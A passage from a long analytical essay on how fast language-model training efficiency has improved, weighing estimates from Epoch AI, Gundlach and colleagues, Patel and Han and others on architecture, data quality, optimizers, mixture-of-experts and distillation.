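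The exchange suggests that the median is more reliable than the average, but the estimates are still noisy. When two models come out close together, even a modest difference in compute can imply an absurdly high yearly rate of improvement. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute and came out about a month later. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

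### Why the estimates differ

The table compares these figures with two others. One comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which models how spending on compute contributes to better algorithms. The other, Ho's 2026 best guess in the Epoch AI essay, covers all training, including post-training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
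|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Next-token loss, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmarks, models with the best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI (Scher) | Benchmarks, catching up to an existing ability | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
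| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Benchmark scores can improve even when next-token loss barely changes. If a developer adds mathematics problems to the training text, the model may do far better on a mathematics test while predicting Wikipedia no more accurately. This can be real progress for people who use the model for mathematics, but the test score makes the gain look broader than it is.

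Post-training also raises the benchmark figures, but most researchers count only the compute used before it. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B. The two were about equal before post-training, and the newer model was clearly better after it. Matching the older model with a tenth of the compute is still fast progress, but the newer model's lead after post-training came from learning to reason at length, which also made it more expensive to run on the same questions.

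Estimates of the gain also depend on which models are tracked. The Rosetta Stone study found a 6-fold gain when it tracked the most capable models of each year, and a 9-fold gain when it tracked those with the best methods for their compute. The most capable models may use compute wastefully because their developers were trying to beat competitors. Catching up to an existing model is easier than leading, because a later developer knows the goal can be reached and can often train on the earlier model's outputs, which is called distillation. The Rosetta Stone study excluded models known to be distilled, while Scher included them.

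The rate of catching up is the relevant measure for the small models that overtook GPT-3, but estimating how good the best model can get on a fixed budget requires the rate at the frontier, which is probably lower. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates from this that training efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to about 30- to 3,000-fold over the five years between the two models.

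Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply similar halving times, with 8 months from Ho and colleagues' fit to next-token loss, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and 7½ months from a study of the falling price of using open models. But prices also depend on how efficiently a model runs and what a company chooses to charge. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed score on a difficult science test fell 13-fold a year, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law*, but this isn't an estimate of training efficiency.

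Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used simulations to test whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate without any growth in compute. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, but in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

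### Has the pace been steady?

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper, says algorithmic efficiency has "steadily improved (exponentially) over the last decade". The estimates can't show that the improvement was steady, because they use a formula in which penalties shrink by the same percentage every year, which produces a smooth curve whether or not progress was smooth.

A single jump in efficiency can produce a fitted trend that looks like steady progress. Suppose efficiency stayed flat for five and a half years, rose about 2,000-fold at once, and then stayed flat for another five and a half. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency, with models spread evenly over the period, would show the compute requirement halving every 8 months. With clean data, the poor fit would be obvious. But published perplexities are noisy, and compute and methods improved at the same time, so it is easy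 to mistake a gain from one for a gain from the other.

Ho and colleagues tested for a lasting change in the rate of progress. They split their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and let the rate differ on either side. Progress was always faster after the split, but only the 2017 split showed a large difference. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and too little data to detect a smaller one.

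This test can't show whether efficiency improved steadily after GPT-3. The last split was at the start of 2020, so the years from GPT-3 to the end of the data in 2023 form a single period. A burst of gains in 2022, when developers corrected the balance between model size and amount of training text, would look the same as steady improvement.

Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents changed over time, so that the benefit of better methods depended on the amount of compute. These fit the data nearly as well, explaining 88 to 91 percent of the variation in results, compared with 91 percent for the preferred formula. If gains do grow with compute, part of the measured trend comes from the increase in compute. Forethought cites a projection, based on small-scale experiments, in which efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew but only about every 13 months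 with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

Later evidence suggests that the pace has changed, although it concerns ability and not efficiency directly. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that the ability of the best models rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of the paper's threshold for an acceleration. On artificial data with no acceleration, its method still detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

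A stronger sign came in November 2026 from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and that had access to confidential data from Anthropic, including results for unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is convinced that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, a German-language news report. If so, Anthropic's gains from methods, data and post-training must have sped up by more than the overall doubling, because the contribution from compute did not speed up.

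## Does the efficiency trend come from many small improvements or a few large ones?

Most of the measured rise in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 probably came from one change in network design, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The gain from this switch grew as developers used more compute, while most other changes to the learning method added little. But GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the switch doesn't explain why smaller models later overtook it.

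The evidence comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues, who rebuilt old methods and trained models with them.

### Swapping old parts into a modern Transformer

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much worse the model performs. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all the versions could reach.

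| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising (rescaling the network's internal numbers) before each block | Normalising after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler procedure | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
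| Cosine schedule for the size of adjustments | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

Researchers usually multiply the gains from individual improvements to estimate the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a Transformer that combined the older position encoding, normalisation, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying gives a gain of 21.7 times, while the measured gain was 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Developers choose a model's parts to work together, so the model does badly when one part is replaced on its own.

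The refinements appear to have gained less than predicted, but the size of the shortfall is less certain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing single training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. Either way, the combined gain from these refinements is far smaller than the thousands-fold gains in the published trend.

### LSTMs and Transformers at growing scale

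An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer relates the tokens in a passage to one another directly, so a chip can process them all at once during training. To see whether the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers, both modern and old-style, of up to 29 million. They tuned the size of the parameter adjustments separately for each design and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute (C):

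modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the unavoidable loss on their text. Ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of a Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14 percent of an LSTM's, so the two curves move apart. Setting the losses equal gives the compute that an LSTM needs to match a given Transformer:

LSTM compute / Transformer compute ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

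Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an avoidable loss of 3.4, which a Transformer reaches with roughly 10^15 FLOP, and 29-fold at an avoidable loss of 2.5, which it reaches with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage.

The old-style Transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's 0.093. Replacing AdamW with SGD also left the slope nearly unchanged. Years of refinements shifted the curve a little without making it much steeper.

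### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The shares in the table are based on the number of doublings in each factor.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's balance of size and data | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
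| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Most of "everything else" is a twofold gain from networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, a figure taken from other studies. The refinements tested in the ablations account for the remaining factor of about 1.3.

The total efficiency gain is large only for models trained with a lot of compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the same algorithmic changes might yield only a 20-fold gain over ten years, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would have brought in that time.

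Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, 6.5 times more. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small, untested techniques could explain the difference. The first version of the paper, which Epoch AI discussed in early 2026, extended the curves further, to 10^23 FLOP, and found a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. That near-perfect match was suspicious because the list omitted techniques that must have contributed something, and the revised total leaves room for them.

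The efficiency gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing is also less certain than the factor of 3.7 suggests. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that figure from DeepMind's original loss formula, although Besiroglu and colleagues had already corrected its coefficients. Under Gundlach and colleagues' reading of Kaplan's rule, a developer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would train a 50-billion-parameter model on 43 billion tokens. With the corrected coefficients, rebalancing that model improves efficiency by a factor of about 2.4. Under DeepMind's reading of the same rule, the model would have about 30 billion parameters, and the factor falls to 1.5.

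The paper's formula gives only a 1.2-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP but about an 11-fold gain at GPT-3's budget. But GPT-3 was better balanced than the rule recommended, so fixing its actual proportions would have given about a 3-fold gain under the published coefficients and a 1.6-fold gain under the corrected ones.

### Two growth rates for the same models

If a technique's advantage over older methods grows with compute, the measured pace of progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers that all use the same algorithm and sparse design, with training budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year.

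Efficiency grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's lead widens as compute budgets grow. At that rate, a 1,000-fold advantage would become about 11,500-fold in five years. If the baseline is instead a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the growth rate is zero because the advantage stays twofold from the first year to the fifth.

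Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is useful for history because it shows how badly LSTMs would have coped with today's compute budgets. Forecasters need the second to estimate how much better next year's methods will be than this year's. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measurements from a fixed starting point could keep showing rapid progress indefinitely even if no developer gained anything over current models.

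It is less clear that Ho and colleagues' trend contains this error. A reader replying to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that the trend was fitted to many Transformers trained at different dates and with different amounts of compute, so the fit should have shown no progress after 2018 if later models were no better than earlier ones at the same compute. That is right in principle, but the fit may not have separated progress over time from growth in compute very well.

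### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The LSTM runs stop at about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates across five more orders of magnitude. In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, gives considerable weight to the case for scale dependence but calls this kind of extrapolation heroic.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the total gain is sensitive to the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents. When they widened or narrowed that gap by a quarter, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. In a harsher test, which also let the curves move away from the measured losses, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing made up most of the gain in both tests, so the ranking of the causes is much more certain than the total.

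Poor tuning can also make an exponent wrong. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, and very few have done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues made a serious attempt, trying one and two layers and dropping a standard safeguard against overfitting because it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But researchers considered SGD hopeless for Transformers until someone found settings that made it nearly competitive, and a similar discovery for large LSTMs would lower the 352 figure.

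Some outside evidence supports the steeper slope. An earlier study of speech models found the same difference between the two designs. At 2017's scale, where the extrapolation covers only about two orders of magnitude, the 77-fold advantage is fairly close to the 60-fold figure from Ho and colleagues.

The models in these experiments read passages of only 128 tokens, so the experiments could not measure the benefit of techniques for handling long documents. Gundlach and colleagues also did not vary the training data, test methods from after 2023, or measure anything other than loss per operation. Scale dependence can't explain all the progress since then, either. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is probably the reason.

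### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who says he has never trained a language model, uses these results to separate improvements to the core learning method from four other kinds of progress. The four are techniques that make long passages practical to process, engineering for particular chips, better data, and changes that efficiency figures measure poorly, such as reinforcement learning and image input.

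For the core method, he credits the Transformer and its proper tuning with a huge gain, and everything else since 2018 with a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes a factor of roughly 3 to sparse designs, under 1.5 to the refinements in the ablations, and 2 to newer tricks. He put the total at only 3 to 5 in an earlier draft, but raised it after readers objected.

Byrnes tested the scheme on nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes splits the 600-fold drop into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for the learning method, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. He chose the last three numbers to fit the total, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible. It is still a useful caution against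 reading the falling cost as a measure of better algorithms.

Chip efficiency in large training runs supports the view that engineering gains have a ceiling. Nvidia's Megatron-LM achieved 30 percent of its chips' theoretical speed in 2019, Google's PaLM achieved 46 percent in 2022, and Meta's Llama 3.1 achieved about 40 percent in 2024. Engineers worked hard over those years, mainly to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grew.

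Another objection in the same reply is that the ablations covered six techniques, while the field has produced more than forty, many of them in recent models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Gundlach answered that most of these came after the period the paper covers, and that he considers several of them important. The objection still matters for the present trend. Forty techniques worth 5 percent each would multiply to a sevenfold gain if they combined perfectly, although the ablations suggest they would not.

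### Muon and sparse expert models

Muon, an alternative to AdamW, is the best-known improvement to the core method since 2023. AdamW sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately, while Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at a time and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon.

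Estimates of the Muon optimizer's value differ widely. *Muon* (2025) found that it reached any given loss with 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute, about a twofold gain in efficiency. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it saved only 10 to 15 percent of the training tokens for models from 100 million to 4 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a speed-up of about 10 percent for models with 1.2 billion parameters, and 20 to 30 percent for a newer variant whose lead grew with longer training.

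Some of that gain can disappear in practice. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but that AdamW did better on language when the two were compared by training time, because Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of its training time. Muon's advantage can also disappear after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning once pretraining had used enough text, and that larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter. A developer who tested Muon only on small models and measured only loss would overestimate its benefit.

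Sparse designs look more like a large step. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, based on earlier comparisons. But *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which covers more than 300 trained models, finds that the advantage over dense models grows with compute as a power law. A 17.5-billion-parameter model trained to test the formula was more than seven times as efficient as a dense equivalent. Forethought cites another study that puts the gain at 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP.

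Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the 2023 total from 3,360 to about 11,800, and changes that depend on scale would then account for about 97 percent of it. Most of this larger gain belongs to later years, because developers learned to use many small experts only gradually. The larger gain also means that progress measured against dense Transformers has not been zero. The lead of expert models over dense ones grows with budget, much as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM did.

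### Many small steps in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best record of small improvements accumulating. Its 82 steps averaged a gain of only about 4 percent. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach had the AI model Claude sort the steps by type and found that changes to the network's design contributed most. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, while faster software contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup.

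He estimates the pace at about 1.6-fold a year for a fixed model size and fixed data. This spreads a total gain of about 30-fold over the seven years since GPT-2, assuming that the contest's starting recipe represents 2019 practice. The contest began only in 2024, and if the gain is spread over its two years instead, the pace is more than fivefold a year. Some of that faster progress came from contestants gathering techniques that already existed.

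Gundlach acknowledges that the assumption also leads to a conflict with the earlier paper. At this scale, the paper's methods imply a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, but the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain. He suspects that the paper missed some innovations and that the contestants tailored some of theirs to the contest.

The speedrun therefore shows that many small steps can add up to a large gain, at least for a model of 124 million parameters. The gains on a second track with a larger model looked similar, though slightly smaller. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work at scale. None of the recorded improvements resembles the Transformer, whose advantage grew with model size.

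### Do large steps need large experiments?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the most valuable advances depend on compute. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, both of which they classed as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7 times each for compute-independent techniques such as rotary encoding and layer normalisation.

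They also trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. Attention is the step in which a Transformer relates tokens to one another. In the table, multi-query attention and sparse attention are versions of this step that need less computation or memory, and FlashAttention is a faster way to run it on a chip.

| Technique | Their class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
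| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues read this as support for their classes, since the last two techniques went from harmful to nearly neutral as the model grew. The evidence is thin because it covers only two sizes, neither "dependent" technique produced a gain at either size, and the gains from the supposedly independent techniques shrank by about half. The figure for sparse attention in the larger model is also doubtful, because that run finished with a lower loss than the baseline and so should have scored above 1.

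*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarised work that Josephson had co-written and went further than that work, saying that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic replying on LessWrong pointed out that researchers had first found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP, which one modern chip can do in roughly an hour. Multi-query attention was also a poor test case, because it is meant to make a finished model run faster and the experiments measured only loss.

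The critic is right about the Transformer. It already had a 29-fold lead in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models, so nobody needed a large budget to notice it, even though a large budget made it far more valuable. But the Chinchilla correction was worth little at small budgets, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is why the mistake it fixed lasted until 2022.

### What was left to gain after GPT-3

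This history fits the view that small models improved through one-time gains better than it fits steady invention. A few large changes, each made once, produced most of the efficiency gain. But these changes became more valuable with every increase in compute, so efficiency kept improving for as long as compute budgets grew. If budgets had stopped growing in 2018, most of the later efficiency gain would not have appeared.

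The models that overtook GPT-3 should be compared with GPT-3 rather than with an LSTM, so the factor of 352 drops out. That leaves a factor of 1.6 to 3 from correcting GPT-3's balance between model size and training data, and at most about 1.3 from refinements, some of which GPT-3 already had. A dense model of 2023 should then have needed between a half and a quarter of GPT-3's compute to match it. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA needed only a quarter, even though Meta had overtrained it, and the known changes to the learning method can barely account for that even on the most generous figures. The most obvious remaining difference is the text Meta trained it on.

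## How much came from better data and from imitating larger models?

Better training text is probably the main remaining reason why the small models of 2022 and 2023 beat GPT-3. Imitating larger models greatly improved later small models, but it can't explain the gains of Chinchilla or the first LLaMA models, which learned from ordinary text. In the most direct experiment so far, better text made training about 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and settings made it less than 4 times as efficient. The models in that experiment were tiny, though.

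### How developers improve the text

Web pages are full of menus, spam and copies of other pages. Developers extract the readable text, delete duplicates and then filter what is left. OpenWebText, a public collection from 2019, contains only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, which limited it to about 9 billion tokens. Newer collections such as UltraFineWeb start from scrapes of the whole web and filter them with a classifier, a small model that predicts which pages will improve a language model's results.

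Developers also decide how often training draws on each source, which is called mixing. DeepMind took 27 percent of Gopher's training text from books and 10 percent from news, although it had collected more news than books.

Synthetic text is text that a model writes for training. A developer might have a large model write mathematics problems with solutions, check the answers by computer and keep the correct ones. Epoch AI compares this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which generated the games it learned from. Synthetic text lets a developer spend more compute on each token of training text without making the model larger.

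### Testing text and model designs separately

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large part of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" comes from better training text. Forecasters usually apply the term to all progress that compute doesn't explain. His main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 family of models, which has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training text included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

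Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and he suggests training old and new designs on old and new text, using the same compute. About a year later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They picked one public model recipe (a network design with its training settings) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best model size each time. They then compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

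| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Counted in doublings, text provided about two-thirds of the total when the two separate gains are added. But the gains overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, about three times what Patel and Han measured when they changed the text and the recipe together. They call the effects mostly independent because adding a fixed score for the text to a fixed score for the recipe explains 88 percent of the variation in results. The compute figures suggest more overlap than that, so two-thirds is only a rough estimate of the text's share.

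The experiment's largest training run used 10^19 FLOP, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm. They also think their method underestimates the benefit of design changes, because many of those changes kept large training runs from breaking down or becoming impractically slow, and runs this small don't have those problems.

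### Evidence from larger models

DataComp-LM, a 2024 study, compared text collections at 10 to 1,000 times that budget. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary, most of the older web collections differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, and DataComp-LM claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection. The threefold spread is more relevant to GPT-3's early successors, whose developers did not have the new collection.

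Better training text could be enough to explain LLaMA's performance. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter version on 1 trillion tokens. By DeepMind's loss formula, a model of that size would have needed about 1.4 trillion tokens to match GPT-3 under the published fit, or 5.7 trillion under the corrected one. To make up the difference, each of Meta's tokens would have had to be worth between 1.4 and 5.7 of OpenAI's. Patel and Han's average rate of improvement for text compounds to a factor of about 3.4 over three years, which is inside that range. This is only a plausibility check, since their rate comes from test scores of very small models and nobody has trained LLaMA's design on GPT-3's text.

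A comparison on HellaSwag, the test of choosing the most likely next event, also suggests that better training text mattered. A critic of Steven Byrnes's account of algorithmic progress plotted scores against compute for DeepMind's Gopher family and two open families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Gopher reached the same scores with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it was the oldest of the three and had a poor balance of model size and data, while Cerebras-GPT followed the Chinchilla ratio. The critic found no algorithm in DeepMind's paper that obviously accounted for Gopher's lead.

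Byrnes replied that the training text could explain it. DeepMind had about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times the amount in the Pile, the public collection behind both open families. He accepted that unpublished methods or better-tuned settings could also explain it. In Patel and Han's tests, the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, which makes his explanation more likely. If he is right, training text may also explain much of Gopher's lead over GPT-3 on MMLU.

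### Why better text is hard to measure

Loss is a poor way to rank text collections. If researchers test every model on the same passages, the model with the lowest loss may be the one whose training text most resembled those passages. Testing each model on unseen text from its own collection doesn't help either, because a model trained only on multiplication tables would predict more of them almost perfectly and be useless for anything else. Patel and Han therefore used loss only to choose the model size for each combination, and compared the collections by test scores.

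How training datasets compare depends on the test. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, code and patents, which probably don't help much with OLMES's questions in everyday English. On a programming test, a model trained on the Pile might well outscore one trained on OpenWebText.

Developers can also choose text because it resembles the tests. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for one exam since birth. He suspects that Llama 2 retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but he doesn't think that knowledge is worth measuring. His view is reasonable if the benchmarks cover what people want from a model. But a 12-fold gain on quiz questions is still worth less than 12 times the compute, which would improve other abilities too. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Anson Ho makes only a small deduction for this, because models apply some of what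 they learn to tasks outside the benchmarks.

### How a small model learns from a larger one

In ordinary training, a model learns from the single token that came next. In distillation, a small model, the student, learns from the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gave to every possible next token. Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into a cup". The teacher might have given "cup" a probability of 60 percent and "mug" 20 percent, so the student learns from the same sentence that "mug" would have been a good answer. Training minimises this quantity, summed over the whole vocabulary:

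distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln(student's probability))

This requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A developer who can see only the answers from another company's model can still train a student in the ordinary way, using those answers as synthetic data.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) divides the total compute into three parts. The table applies this breakdown to a student with 7 billion parameters that learns from 1 trillion tokens. Its teacher is the size of Chinchilla and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

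| Step | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |

The total is about 18 times the compute for the student alone. Efficiency estimates usually count only the student's training, so they show a large gain even if producing the ability in the first place still takes as much compute as before.

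Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested when distillation is worthwhile, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. If a developer wants just one student model and has to train a teacher model for it to imitate, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or has other uses, but ordinary training catches up once the student has been trained enough. Larger students need more training to reach that point. Distillation can therefore get a small model to a given loss sooner, but it doesn't reduce the lowest loss a model of that size can reach.

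The experiments also showed that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for the student to match, and eventually the student's own loss rises. The experiments covered only next-token loss and direct imitation of the teacher's probabilities. They provide little evidence about how much a small model gains from training on a larger model's worked solutions, which may be more useful for mathematics or programming.

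Most of the well-known examples of distillation date from 2024 or later. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's own models as families in which distillation beat ordinary training, although another team found the opposite. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably also distilled from larger models.

### Can developers repeat these gains?

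Filtering helps less and less as training runs grow, because a strict filter leaves less text. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of web text and keeps the best tenth. The remaining 1 trillion tokens are enough to train a balanced model of 50 billion parameters in one pass, which takes about as much compute as GPT-3. With 100 times the compute, a balanced model needs 10 trillion tokens, so the developer must either train on the filtered text ten times or restore everything the filter removed. Patel and Han point out that most of the collections they tested were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, so their 12-fold gain came from using up a fixed stock of text.

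Filters can still be improved, and finding better ones may be easy to automate. Patel and Han credit the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that much past progress in text came from trying a change, training a model and checking the result, which AI systems could do themselves. Automation could bring the remaining gains sooner, but it wouldn't add to the stock of text.

Unlike filtering, buying new training material can be repeated. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, mostly from the large AI laboratories. Some of the newer material is practice environments, such as close copies of shopping websites where a model can learn to complete tasks. Each purchase is expensive and improves mainly the skills it covers. Millidge saw the need for so much of this material as a reason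 to expect human-level AI somewhat later.

It is less clear how far synthetic text can replace human text. Patel and Han didn't test this. They say pretraining progress will stall if the benefits of synthetic text turn out to be limited, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

Distillation can be repeated whenever a better teacher appears. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main reason why the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. In that account, each new generation of small models learns from a new generation of large ones. The small models' progress then partly repeats the large models' earlier progress, and treating the two as separate evidence of better methods would count some gains twice. Because of the capacity gap, a student of fixed size can't benefit indefinitely from better teachers, at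 least by matching their probabilities.

Distillation contributes much less to the most capable models, because their developers have no better model to copy. The reasoning model o3 may be a partial exception, since Ho thinks OpenAI could have distilled some of it from the larger GPT-4.5.

Companies with little compute depend on distillation more than the leaders do. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation can help such companies catch up with existing models, but if the leaders stopped improving, there would soon be nothing new to distill.

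## Has next-word prediction kept improving since GPT-3.5?

Next-word prediction has kept improving since GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the original ChatGPT, but very unevenly. At OpenAI, most of the improvement came in two bursts, one before GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the other in 2026. In between, many people concluded that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would bring little further improvement. Loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make it possible to check this.

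### The belief that pretraining had stalled

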